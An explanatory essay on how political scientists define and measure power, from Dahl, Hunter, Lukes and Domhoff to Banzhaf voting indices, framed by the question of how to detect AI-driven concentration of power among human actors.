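# Why it is hard to tell who holds real power, and what that means for measuring whether AI concentrates it

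## What does it mean to have power, and when is it concentrated?

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl describes an imaginary company, the XYZ Corporation. Its president appears to be in charge because the top officials comply at once whenever he announces a new policy. But every policy he announces has come to him first from the head of the sales department, who therefore seems to make the decisions.

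Power here means the ability of a person, group, company or government to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Political scientists and sociologists have studied for decades who has this ability in a given town, firm or country, and over which matters, but they still disagree about how to find out. The question has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence, because some researchers expect AI to concentrate power and want to be able to tell if it does.

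Formal power is the authority that a law, constitution, charter or contract gives to an office or body, such as a president's veto or a board's right to dismiss a chief executive. Informal power is the ability to shape outcomes without a written rule that grants it. The head of sales seems to have it at XYZ, and so does an aide whose advice a president always takes. Anyone can look up who holds formal power, but informal power may leave no record, as when someone uses it in a phone call that nobody noted. Dahl thought that a dated record of who took which position first would clear up much of the mystery about White House aides such as Harry Hopkins and Sherman Adams.

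People draw this distinction in everyday life. Steven Lukes (2005) remarks in *Power* that people who deal with officials need to know both what formal powers those officials hold and what they can really do for them or to them, given the officials' situation and character. Real power can exceed formal power or fall short of it, as when a minister has the legal right to sack a general but does not dare to use it.

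### Power as a difference between two probabilities

Many modern definitions go back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs (2026) still borrow from his wording in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. On Weber's definition, power comes in degrees, and a powerful actor can sometimes lose. He leaves open how to tell whether the actor's will affected the outcome.

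Dahl got at this with a pair of cases. A man on a street corner silently commands the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, and nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who waves the same traffic down a side street does have power over it. So A has power over B, for Dahl, to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would otherwise have left undone. His measure subtracts one probability from another:

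M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

When M is 1, B always does x if A acts and never does it otherwise. When M is 0, A's action makes no difference. M can also be negative. In Dahl's example, a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request reliably makes the boy go swimming instead. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, William Riker (1964) pointed out that negative power is still usable, because someone who knows that his orders provoke the opposite can order the opposite of what he wants.

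In an invented example, a minister wants a regulator to delay a new rule. The probability of a delay is 0.6 if she phones him and 0.5 if she does not. Her power over him, in this matter and by this means, is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. An observer who knew only about the calls might count six delays after ten calls and conclude that the minister usually gets her way, even though about five of those delays would have happened without her.

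The 0.5 is hard to measure because it is a counterfactual. It describes what the regulator would have done if the minister had not called, which nobody can observe on a day when she did. Comparing those days with days when she made no call can be misleading, because she probably chooses when to call. If she calls only when the regulator is already wavering, delays will be far more common after her calls than on other days, and the comparison will overstate her power. It will understate her power if she saves her calls for hopeless cases.

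Dahl ran into this himself when he and two colleagues set out to rank thirty-four United States senators who had served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. Ideally, they would have compared what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill, worked against it, or did nothing. But nobody had systematically recorded what senators did before a vote, so the researchers used the votes themselves. A recorded vote is always for or against, so they lost the "did nothing" cases that were supposed to supply the baseline.

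Dahl saw that his ranking could credit senators with influence they didn't have. A senator who took no position, guessed how the majority would vote and voted with it, whom Dahl called the chameleon, would rank at the top without having influenced anyone. A senator who copied the most powerful man in the chamber would rank as high as the man he copied. These problems arose even in the Senate, where outsiders can see more than in most institutions. Dahl kept his formula anyway, arguing that researchers who know what an ideal measurement would look like at least know how the available one falls short. That seems right, though this is a modest standard for a measure.

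The minister can also influence the regulator without calling him. If he knows what she wants and would rather not annoy her, some of his 0.5 chance of delaying without a call comes from anticipating her wishes. Political scientists call this an anticipated reaction, when one actor changes its behaviour in advance because of what it expects another to do. Suppose, again with an invented number, that the chance of a delay would be only 0.1 if the minister did not care either way. Her wish alone then raises it by 0.4, and the phone call adds another 0.1. The 1957 measure, applied to the call, captures only the 0.1 that the call adds.

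In 1976, according to David Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl followed his student Jack Nagel and redefined power as the effect of A's preferences, rather than A's actions, on B's behaviour. Dahl thought the main gain was that anticipated reactions became easier to take into account. The new definition is better theory but harder to apply, because an observer now has to know what the minister wants as well as what she does. It also casts doubt on the XYZ Corporation example, since the head of sales may have proposed only policies he expected the president to like.

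Scholars also disagree about whether power requires intention. Baldwin thinks the word "get" in Dahl's definition implies a purpose, but Dahl wrote in 1957 that his measure did not depend on what the actor intended. Lukes counts unintended effects as power if the actor could have foreseen them. For example, a firm that raises its prices or moves its investment closes off choices for people it has never heard of. Defining power by the outcomes an actor favours excludes most such side effects. This keeps the inquiry manageable but may miss much of what a large company does to the people around it.

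### Bases, means, scope and amount

Dahl wrote that it is true but not very useful to say a president has some power over Congress, until someone specifies the base, means, scope and amount of that power. A base of power is a resource that an actor can use to influence others. For an American president facing a senator, the bases include jobs to hand out, the constitutional veto, a following among voters and personal charm. These have no effect until the president uses them, and the means are the ways he does so, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. Scope is the range of matters on which he can influence the senator, and the amount of power is the change in probability, M in the formula. In another of Dahl's examples, a student has about a one in a hundred chance of reading a book over the holidays, even when his teacher asks him to. When the teacher threatens to fail him,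 the chance rises to about ninety-nine in a hundred. The base is the teacher's right to fail him, the means is the threat, the scope is the student's holiday reading and the amount is 0.98.

A person can have almost total power over almost nothing. Lukes compares two ministers, one who can push through a single policy he cares about and another who can win on several different issues. He likens power over one issue to money that is hard to spend on anything else. Other things being equal, the minister with the wider scope has more power, but other things are seldom equal, because one issue may matter far more than the rest.

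Dahl found no general way to add up the dimensions of power. He could almost always get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would have preferred to leave town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought nobody could say which of them had more power without first deciding to treat the two relationships as comparable, and that decision depends on what the research is for. Anyone who asks whether a chip maker is more powerful than a defence ministry must make the same decision.

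### Mistaking resources or victories for power

Because power is hard to observe, researchers tend to look for something they can count instead. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, Peter Morriss built on a distinction by the philosopher Anthony Kenny to warn against two ways of doing this, and Lukes takes up both warnings.

The vehicle fallacy is the mistake of equating power with the resources used to exercise it. An analyst who makes this mistake adds up soldiers, weapons or wealth and concludes that whoever has the most is the most powerful. Lukes's counterexamples are Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where the United States had military superiority but could not get the results it wanted.

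The exercise fallacy mistakes the use of power for power itself, so that only people who have been seen to win count as powerful. But power is an ability, and people can have an ability without using it. Writers and journalists under an authoritarian regime often censor themselves, so the regime rarely needs to ban their work or arrest them. A researcher who counted bans and arrests would find that the most intimidated country looked like one of the freest. Lukes still thinks resources and victories can be evidence of who has power, as long as researchers don't confuse them with power itself.

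The objection to measuring power by resources may be too strong. Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that equating power with resources is not a fallacy if the resources are measured against what other people hold. What a million dollars can do for someone in a political fight depends on how much money everyone else has. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Because market share is relative, it is a better guide to Nvidia's position than the number of chips it sold. But it doesn't show whether Nvidia could refuse a government's demand, or on which matters its largest customers would give way to it.

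### When power becomes concentrated

Power concentration is a shift of power over important matters to fewer actors, whom others are less able to contest or remove. Counting the actors is easy, but it doesn't measure how much they control. A committee that sets interest rates may be a handful of people with fixed terms and great influence over one matter. A junta of the same size that also runs the police, the courts and the press has concentrated far more power. It also matters how easily others can contest or remove those in power. A dominant firm whose customers could leave next month is in a weaker position than one whose customers have nowhere else to go.

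A change can leave fewer people making decisions while also making them easier to remove. For example, a cabinet of twenty might hand its decisions to a committee of five, while parliament gains the right to dismiss the committee by a simple vote. Whether power has become more concentrated depends on how likely parliament is to use that right, and on whether the committee behaves as though it might.

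Formal definitions of power disagree about whether its total is fixed, so that whatever one person loses another must gain. Riker compared five definitions and found at least four distinct meanings among them. He imagined three people with equal chances of settling an outcome and no influence over one another. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had measured power as each voter's chance of casting the deciding vote, which gives each of the three a power of one third, and under their definition the shares always add up to one. Under Dahl's definition, nobody in the group has power over anybody else, so the total is zero.

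So on a measure like Shapley and Shubik's, any influence that ordinary citizens lose has by construction gone to someone else, while on Dahl's it may just have disappeared. Lukes warns against assuming that wherever people lack power, somebody must have taken it from them, which he calls the paranoid fallacy. For example, many people in large cities cannot find decent housing they can afford, partly because of the uncoordinated choices of renters, buyers, lenders and developers, none of whom set out to produce that result. He adds that officials who could fix the problem but do not are responsible for it, and in that sense powerful. Evidence that most people have less say than before is therefore a reason to look for concentration, but does not by itself show that power has become concentrated.

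Stead and Hobbs set a much higher bar for what they call extreme AI-driven power concentration. They mean a situation in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people", with the result so firmly built into the structure of society that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power may be economic, political or military, or it may be power over what people know and believe. The definition has three parts, and a case has to meet all of them:

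- **Acquisition.** AI has to enable the actor to gain the power. The actor might have sole access to the best systems, control the hardware they run on, or be better placed than others to exploit AI, as a government with a large security apparatus would be.
- **Disempowerment.** The actor has to use that power in a way that disempowers most people, whether through politics, the economy, force or control of information.
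- **Entrenchment.** The new order has to keep itself in place, for example because a ruler no longer depends on generals and officials who could once have turned against him.

A company that grew enormously rich from AI while elections, courts and rivals kept working would meet only the acquisition test. An AI-enabled coup that collapsed within a year would fail the entrenchment test. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets a similarly high bar. Even seizing a government would not meet it, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions. Power could therefore become much more concentrated before either definition applied. Entrenchment also raises the same difficulty as Dahl's formula. Calling an order irreversible is a claim about what would happen if people tried to reverse it, and where nobody dares to try, an observer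 has little evidence.

People expect AI to affect who holds power mainly because it could replace the human cooperation that large undertakings have always needed. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Leaders of projects that large have to convince many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. If AI systems did the work instead, leaders would have much less need to convince anyone. Developers may also keep the most capable systems to themselves, since companies already use some models they have not released, and a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could pull further ahead of everyone else. 80,000 Hours counts AI-driven concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems but acknowledges that it may not happen. A surge of AI-driven research might not last, which would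 let other developers catch up. If competition between developers stays strong, ordinary customers will keep getting better models, and differences in what people can do might even shrink.

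## Why do different methods find different people in charge?

To tell whether power is passing to fewer people, we first have to find out who has it now. In the 1950s and 1960s, American social scientists tried to do this for individual cities, where one researcher might be able to interview many of the people involved. They reached opposite conclusions. The sociologist Floyd Hunter reported in 1953 that a small circle of businessmen made policy in Atlanta, while Robert Dahl reported in 1961 that no such circle ran New Haven, Connecticut. Those who sided with Dahl became known as pluralists, and they called Hunter and his followers elitists.

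Hunter and Dahl may have reached different conclusions because Atlanta and New Haven were different. But they also looked for power in different ways, so the contrast could come from their methods. Baldwin thinks the community power debate that followed was mainly about operational definitions, the rules a researcher uses to decide what counts as power in practice. He thinks it had little to do with the abstract concept of power that Dahl set out in 1957.

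### Listing the people at the top

In the positional method, a researcher picks the institutions that seem to matter and lists the people who run them. The researcher then uses public records to find out where those people studied, which clubs they belong to and which other boards they sit on. If a small social group's share of the top posts is far larger than its share of the population, or if the same people hold posts in different institutions, the researcher takes this as a sign of power.

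C. Wright Mills, another sociologist, used this method for the whole United States in *The Power Elite* (1956). He concluded that the corporate rich, political insiders and military chiefs formed an overlapping group that made the decisions with national consequences, although he did not think they controlled history. G. William Domhoff points out in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* that Mills avoided the Marxist term "ruling class" because it assumed that an economic class could turn its wealth into political power, which research still had to show.

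The pluralists thought Mills had made a similar leap himself by assuming that people who hold a post control what happens. Two directors who went to the same school may want opposite things. At Dahl's imaginary XYZ Corporation, a positional study would rank the president above the head of sales who supplies all his policies. Dahl complained in 1958 that neither Mills nor Hunter had seriously tried to test his main hypothesis on specific cases. The positional method's great advantage is that it uses public records, so other researchers can check the work and repeat it ten years later.

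### Asking who matters in Atlanta

Hunter, who had been a social worker before he became a sociologist, used the reputational method, which meant asking well-informed people who the powerful were. Domhoff, a sociologist who has long defended Hunter, writes in *Atlanta* that Hunter ran a neighbourhood club for poor boys in the city until 1948. He lost the job for letting the former vice president Henry Wallace use a room there for a speech against segregation. When Hunter returned for his doctoral research, he already had a rough idea of how Atlanta worked, so it matters how he chose his names.

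Hunter began by collecting lists of leaders. The Chamber of Commerce listed business leaders, the League of Women Voters listed government officials, and the Community Council listed civic leaders. Reporters and civic leaders added people prominent in society, bringing the total to 175 names. Fourteen judges, most of them professionals who knew the city well, picked the top leaders from the lists, and Hunter kept the 40 people with the most votes. He managed to interview 27 of them, asking whom they considered most important, how well they knew the others and which two issues mattered most to the city. He added anyone missing from the list whom at least four interviewees named, which brought in five more people.

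Most of the people Hunter interviewed thought that a few men ran Atlanta, chiefly the owners, top executives and lawyers of its biggest banks, department stores and other businesses. These men lived in the same neighbourhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. Hunter described overlapping "crowds" rather than a single pyramid, so the bankers might lead on one matter and the utility companies on another.

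Hunter was most interested in where policies came from. An idea usually started over lunch or at a club, then went to friends in other crowds and on to two private discussion groups, the 49 Club and the 101 Club. The Chamber of Commerce or a civic organisation proposed it in public only after its backers had settled the main points. A researcher who started with the public debate would have missed who made those decisions. But businessmen often dropped an idea early if they expected resistance from local associations or the public, so people outside the clubs also had some power over which policies were proposed.

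Critics objected that Hunter's judges might all share the same mistaken picture of the city, that newspaper coverage or a single success might give someone a reputation for power, and that the answers would depend on how he worded the questions. One of his own results supports the objection about wording. Most of his interviewees named the chairman of Coca-Cola as Atlanta's most important leader, but 21 of the 27 would have chosen the chairman of Georgia Power & Light to head a new policy committee. Domhoff attributes this to the Coca-Cola chairman being too busy with state and national affairs to bother with most local ones. That is plausible, but it means that asking who is most powerful is different from asking who would take charge locally.

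Whom Hunter asked also affected which issues looked important. Of the 26 top leaders who answered, 23 named a plan for growth as one of the city's two main issues. He also interviewed 34 leaders from the Black community, and they cared most about better schools and housing.

### Tracing decisions in New Haven

Dahl used the decisional method, taking particular decisions and trying to find out who had prevailed in each. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he credited people with direct influence if they successfully initiated proposals or vetoed them. He studied three issue areas: party nominations, public education and urban redevelopment. Redevelopment was a federally financed programme that allowed cities to buy and clear land they classed as slums, then resell it to developers, businesses and universities.

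Dahl wanted to know whether New Haven's richest and most socially prominent people ran the city. He drew up two lists, which Domhoff describes in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* One had 238 "economic notables", such as bank directors and large property owners. The other had 231 "social notables", from families that had attended the local debutante ball. Only 24 people were on both lists.

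Neither group did much in the first two issue areas. Party leaders chose the candidates for mayor without help from the notables. In education, Dahl looked at eight decisions from 1953 to 1959, on matters such as eye tests, teacher promotions and money for school libraries, and found that no economic notable played any part. Nearly everyone who got their way had an official role in the school system, and the most important were Mayor Richard Lee and his appointees to the Board of Education.

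Redevelopment attracted more notables. They took part 27 times as often as chance would predict, though they made up only a tenth of the participants. Many sat on an advisory committee that, in Dahl's view, simply approved what Mayor Lee wanted. Dahl credited redevelopment to Lee and his aides, who had to coax businessmen, developers, federal officials and voters into supporting it.

Dahl called New Haven a city of "dispersed inequalities" because different people led in different areas. A banker had money but few votes, while a popular politician had votes and jobs to hand out but might have little money. Dahl still thought that only a tiny group had much direct influence, and that most citizens had moderate indirect influence because elected leaders kept voters' wishes in mind.

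His method also detected a change over time. Before 1953 separate sets of leaders had mostly kept to their own areas, but as mayor, Lee was at the centre of a "grand coalition of coalitions". A decisional study can therefore detect power gathering around one person, even when its author calls the city pluralist.

Dahl rejected the idea that businessmen secretly ruled New Haven, partly because none of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for the study had hinted at it. He added that scholars and reporters had easily uncovered hidden rulers in other cities, so a secret group in New Haven was even less likely to have escaped notice. This second argument is weak because Dahl could cite only cities where hidden rulers had been discovered.

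*Power in New Haven* (1972), a critical reassessment of Dahl's book, questions giving credit to whoever starts a successful proposal. The British MP Sidney Silverman introduced a bill to abolish hanging, which was heading for failure until the government rearranged parliamentary business to get it through. Silverman started the bill and won, but he needed the government's help. The reassessment also observes that Black residents hardly appear in Dahl's book, although most of New Haven's important disputes of the early 1960s, including those over busing and integrated housing, concerned their treatment. Dahl's choice of three issue areas determined whose victories and defeats he would see.

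### A second look at New Haven

Domhoff gathered new evidence on New Haven in the 1970s and again in the 1990s. He used archives that Dahl had not consulted or could not access, and transcripts of Dahl's own interviews, which Dahl let him see. He is openly contemptuous of the pluralists, but much of his evidence is specific enough to judge on its merits.

He first redid the comparison of business leaders with high society. He counted people as upper class if they belonged to at least one of three social clubs, whose members' families made up about 0.8 per cent of the county's population. Of the 319 directors and law partners in the city's main business network, 56 per cent belonged to one of these clubs. So did 24 of the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank. Even on Dahl's own list of economic notables, 43 per cent were members, whereas Dahl had found only about 10 per cent of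 them on his debutante lists. Those two figures differ because they rest on different definitions of high society, applied to the same businessmen.

Domhoff also thinks Dahl picked issues that the notables had little reason to care about. Most of them lived in the suburbs, so party rules barred them from leading the city's parties. Those who lived in New Haven often sent their children to private schools. Business wanted the schools to spend little, and Domhoff says it had a "hammerlock" on the school system through the Board of Finance, which controlled the school budget and consisted mostly of businessmen. But the mayor appointed the board, so its membership fits Dahl's account too.

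Redevelopment is the most important part of Domhoff's case. Business leaders and city planners had worked on it since the early 1940s, long before Lee took office in 1954. In 1944 Douglas Orr, an architect whose clients included Yale University, proposed clearing the housing from an area called Oak Street to make room for roads, businesses, medical offices and homes for professionals and graduate students. Domhoff says the city's first redevelopment project followed Orr's recommendations exactly.

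Dahl blamed the long delay partly on officials before Lee, who saw no political gain in redevelopment. Domhoff argues that the city was waiting for the harbour to be deepened, for the state to settle the route of a new turnpike and for Congress to change the law. He also found that the business network shared many directors with the Chamber of Commerce, which had spent years pushing for redevelopment.

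Some of his best evidence comes from Dahl's own interviews. Dahl thought Yale was politically weak, but Yale's president told him the Oak Street project would have died without the university's offer to buy the land, because federal rules required a firm bid from a private buyer. A member of the mayor's redevelopment staff told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing in town got done without the support of the First New Haven National Bank, and the assistant noted that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter.

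Yale evidently had something close to a veto over the Oak Street project, and Dahl missed how important that was. It is less clear that business leaders ran redevelopment as a whole. According to an article on the history website Bunk, New Haven's programme had much less support from local business than Pittsburgh's. In 1957 Lee and his chief aide, Edward Logue, took two planeloads of New Haven's leaders to Pittsburgh to show them what that city had done, a trip they would hardly have needed if business had been running the programme. Domhoff himself accepts that most top business leaders ended up playing little part, while Lee, his aides and Prescott Bush, a senator and Yale trustee, did the essential work with the federal government.

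By 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 per resident in federal redevelopment grants, compared with $453 in Newark, the next highest. Domhoff attributes this almost entirely to Yale, especially its connection to Bush, but an unusually skilful mayor could also have brought in that much money. Two different distributions of power can therefore produce the same evidence, a problem called observational equivalence. Because Mayor Lee, Yale and the leading businessmen mostly wanted the same thing, a record of who won cannot show who would have prevailed if they had disagreed.

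### Does the method decide the answer?

In 1966 the sociologist John Walton reviewed 33 studies covering 55 communities and found that a researcher's method predicted the results to some extent. Researchers who used the reputational method tended to report a pyramid with a small group at the top, while those who traced decisions more often found rival factions or coalitions that changed with the issue. Walton also found that sociologists were more inclined to ask about reputations and political scientists more inclined to trace decisions.

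We cannot tell from this pattern which method was at fault, because nobody assigned methods to cities at random. Researchers who expected to find an elite may have chosen the towns most likely to have one. Using several methods in the same city would be more informative.

M. Kent Jennings, a political scientist of the pluralist school, did this in Atlanta some years after Hunter. His main study turned up 57 of the 59 names from his own pilot study, including 23 of Hunter's top 27. This shows only that the reputational method gives consistent answers, which could still be wrong. Jennings also looked at actual decisions and found that most of the people with a reputation for influence had been influential in at least one issue area. He concluded that the method was neither as infallible as its supporters claimed nor as misleading as its critics insisted. Domhoff cites a 1963 study of Dallas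 in which the positional, reputational and decisional methods all identified the same people. The pluralists replied that southern cities like Atlanta and Dallas were unusual.

They may have been right about that. If the same businessmen hold the top posts, are reputed to be powerful and win the public disputes, almost any method will identify them. In a city like New Haven, where a popular mayor worked alongside rich institutions, each method captures a different part of how the city is run. Agreement between methods is therefore good evidence that power is concentrated, but disagreement could mean either that power is dispersed or that one method has missed something.

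### Issues that never come up

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that the decisional method would miss one use of power in any city. A researcher who studies decisions looks at proposals that somebody has put forward, but powerful people can also keep an issue off the agenda so that no open decision on it is ever taken. Bachrach and Baratz came to call this a nondecision.

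Suppose a factory owner in an invented town dislikes ten proposals. Councillors quietly drop six because they don't want trouble with him. The other four come to a vote, and he defeats one. A researcher who studies only the votes will report that he wins one time in four, although seven of the ten proposals ended as he wanted. But crediting him with all seven would also be a mistake, because the councillors might have dropped some of the six anyway if the town couldn't afford them.

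Baldwin thinks this criticism fits one part of Dahl's book better than the whole. *Who Governs?* used six measures of influence, and Bachrach and Baratz attacked only the one that counts proposals initiated or vetoed. Dahl also discussed issues that never arose, and the myths and rules of the game that kept them from arising. But the book's best-known results were based on who initiated or vetoed proposals, so the criticism does affect his main conclusion.

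Lukes went further in 1974, arguing that people who can keep a demand off the agenda may also be able to stop others from wanting to make it. He distinguished three dimensions of power. In the first, one side beats another in an open conflict. In the second, it keeps the other side's grievance from coming up for a decision. In the third, it influences what people believe and want, against their own interests, so that they never form the grievance.

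Dahl acknowledged in *Who Governs?* that "leaders also shape preferences". He expected them to be better at it when they were united, because citizens would then have no other source of information. When leaders disagreed, each group could counter the others' attempts at persuasion. His method could help to establish how divided leaders were, and so how far they could shape what people wanted. Lukes thought this did not address the hardest case, in which people don't complain and there is no decision to trace.

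### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson tried to study such a case in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, and both had badly polluted air. East Chicago passed a law to control it in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. Crenson wanted to know why Gary took so much longer.

Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, which had built the town. East Chicago had several steel companies and no comparable party organisation when it passed its law. According to Crenson, U.S. Steel delayed action in Gary without having to campaign against it. Its reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the issue, because they expected to get nowhere without its support. The law Gary eventually passed also took account of the company's wishes, although the company had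 said little about them.

A study of decisions in Gary during the 1950s would have found no major fight over clean air, and so no major defeat for its supporters. It would also have found almost no political activity by U.S. Steel. By the decisional method, the company would have looked politically unimportant when, if Crenson is right, its power over this issue was greatest.

Besides comparing two towns, Crenson used interviews with local leaders in 51 American cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. This makes it harder to dismiss Gary as a special case. But Crenson was now measuring industry's power by reputation, which was Hunter's method, so the objections to that method apply here too, though with less force. If officials keep quiet because they believe a company is powerful, their belief has an effect even if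 it is exaggerated.

### Can anyone test for power that leaves no trace?

The pluralists objected that these claims could not be tested. Nelson Polsby, a former student of Dahl's, pointed out that any town fails to do an endless number of things, so a researcher has no clear grounds for picking out one and blaming its absence on a powerful group. The theory also seemed impossible to disprove. If businessmen won an open fight, that showed their power, and if there was no fight, that could show that they had suppressed it. Polsby and his allies also disliked the suggestion that a professor might know better than a town's residents what they wanted. If residents said they were satisfied, the pluralists preferred to believe them unless there was evidence to the contrary.

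Crenson's comparison largely answers the objection about endless non-events. East Chicago shows that a steel town of that period could pass a pollution law, so the lack of one in Gary needs explaining in a way that the lack of a policy no similar town had adopted would not. The comparison is weaker evidence of why Gary waited, because the two towns differed in their party organisations as well as in their number of steel companies, so U.S. Steel may not have been the whole reason.

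Gary's steelworkers may also have preferred dirty air to losing their jobs. Lukes says they would rather not be poisoned, but he assumes that cleaner air need not put them out of work. Baldwin replies that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter", because people have several interests and must trade them off. If the workers knew about the pollution and accepted it to keep their jobs, nobody had tricked them into wanting the wrong thing.

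Baldwin's objection weakens the case for the third dimension more than the case for the second. If the workers wanted cleaner air but kept quiet because they thought U.S. Steel might cut jobs in response, the company would have had power over them even if their beliefs were accurate. But workers who feared losing their jobs and workers who didn't mind the smoke would have been equally silent, so we cannot tell them apart from Crenson's comparison alone.

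In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa tried to tell whether people were quiet because they were content or because they had given up. He studied a poor coal-mining valley in the Appalachian mountains, where a British-owned company held most of the land and residents seldom protested. Starting from the company's acquisition of the land, he traced how defeats had taught people not to try again. He also looked for moments when the company's hold weakened or people found outside support. If residents had been content all along, they should have had no more complaints at those moments than before. Gaventa found that some of them did begin to challenge the company.

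This is the strongest reply to the pluralists because it relies on evidence that could have contradicted it. But outside organisers bring their own ideas, so residents who join a protest may have acquired a new grievance instead of voicing an old one. Evidence from before the organisers arrived, such as private complaints or earlier attempts to resist, helps to tell the two apart. The test also requires control to weaken at some point. If it never does, a researcher may wait decades without learning whether people are content or afraid.

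The problem was hardest for Lukes, because he claimed that power could work against people's real interests without their knowing it. Critics called this unscientific, paternalist, or Marxism in disguise. Lukes answered that people's real interests are what they would choose if they were relatively free of the power in question. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, written with Hayward, he accepts that this third dimension of power is usually hidden, so researchers have to infer it from what people would otherwise have thought and done. Sometimes there is evidence for this. He had pointed, for example, to low-caste Indians who converted to Islam or Buddhism when they had the opportunity, which suggests that they had not accepted their place in the caste system.

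That makes some claims about shaped wants testable, but it does not supply a general test. People always form their wants under somebody's influence, and researchers can disagree about which influences to remove before asking what people would choose. By 2005, as Baldwin recounts, Lukes had given up his earlier view that power must harm the people subject to it, since teachers and parents can use power to help. He also conceded that people have multiple interests that often conflict, which makes it harder to say what the residents of Gary really wanted.

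Even good evidence that someone has shaped people's wants may not reveal who did it. Clarissa Hayward, a political scientist who co-wrote the dialogue *Nobody to Shoot?* with Lukes, argues that many limits on people's lives come from social arrangements that no identifiable person controls. Lukes, as in his example of the housing shortage, speaks of power only where a particular person could have made a difference. Hayward thinks this leaves out forms of domination that a society could remedy. A researcher might therefore show that the people of a town would have wanted something else under other conditions, and still be unable to say who is in charge.

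## Can formal rules and votes show who can block a decision?

Power should be easier to locate in a body that votes under published rules, because anyone can look up how many votes each member has and how many a proposal needs, then work out who could stop it. But members also make agreements outside the rules, and these can matter more than the votes.

### Counting critical votes

The *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, which six countries signed in Rome in 1957, created a Council of Ministers with one member from each government. For many decisions, it gave Germany, France and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. For these decisions, a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive body, needed twelve of the seventeen votes to pass.

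Luxembourg had a vote under this rule but no voting power. The usual way to show this is the Banzhaf index, which the British geneticist Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and the American lawyer John Banzhaf later reinvented. To calculate it, list every coalition with enough votes to win. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Count the coalitions to which each member is critical, and divide by the total for all members:

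index of member i = (coalitions to which i is critical) ÷ (sum of that count over all members)

Fourteen coalitions could win in the 1958 Council. Eight of them contain all three large states, with any combination of the small ones. The other six contain two large states plus Belgium and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg. Germany, France and Italy are each critical to ten coalitions, Belgium and the Netherlands to six each, and Luxembourg to none. Across all six countries, these counts add up to 42, so each large state has an index of 10/42, or 5/21. Belgium and the Netherlands have 3/21 each, and Luxembourg has zero.

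Luxembourg's one vote could help only a group of countries that had exactly eleven votes without it. No such group could exist, because every other country had an even number of votes.

For decisions that did not require a Commission proposal, the treaty also required the twelve votes to come from at least four countries. Germany, France and Italy could not pass these measures by themselves, and Luxembourg could be the fourth country they needed. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), an article in the journal *Games*, points out that most accounts of Luxembourg's powerlessness leave this rule out.

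The same article doubts that Luxembourg was powerless even when the Council voted on Commission proposals. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had a close economic partnership and may have agreed on a common position before Council meetings. If any two of them could bind the third, they would have cast their five votes together, and Luxembourg would have had as much power as Belgium. Belgium need not have lost any power, since its choice would have been critical in six of the 32 ways the other five countries could vote yes or no, with or without the bloc. But the article assumes that the three countries voted together, without checking this against a record of their votes.

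An informal agreement changed the Council much more. In 1965 France began boycotting its meetings. Pierre Werner, the prime minister of Luxembourg, chaired talks the following year and proposed a compromise: when a country's vital interests were at stake, the governments would keep negotiating until they found a solution everyone could accept. The treaty's majority rules stayed the same, but Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) write that the agreement gave every member state a veto until the mid-1980s.

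The table compares the Banzhaf index under the two written rules with what it would have been under the two informal arrangements.

| Arrangement | Germany, France, Italy (each) | Belgium, Netherlands (each) | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 17 votes | 23.8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| 12 votes from at least four countries | 21.4% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| 12 of 17 votes, with the three small countries voting together | 22.2% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
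| Every country has a veto | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Someone who knew only the treaty would have used the top two rows, but after 1966 the bottom row was probably more accurate whenever a government felt strongly about a decision.

The index is also a poor guide to blocking. When all six countries have a veto, each is critical in only one of the 32 ways the others can vote, because a single refusal by another country would defeat the proposal anyway. Under the twelve-vote rule, France was critical in ten. By that count, France lost most of its power in 1966, just when it gained the ability to stop a proposal alone. France had lost the ability to get proposals through, which the Banzhaf index combines with the ability to block them.

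The index treats every coalition as equally likely, whatever the members want. That makes sense for people drafting a constitution, who cannot know what future governments will want, but it helps less in finding out who shaped a particular law. The index also leaves out the Commission, which had no vote in the Council. Yet under the treaty, the Council needed only twelve votes to accept a Commission proposal but a unanimous vote to amend it. The Commission could therefore choose the proposal it liked best among those that would get twelve votes.

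### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined veto players as the individuals or groups whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In the United States these are the president, the House of Representatives and the Senate. In a coalition government they are usually the member parties. Tsebelis expected policy to change less in countries with more veto players, and in countries whose veto players had very different preferences.

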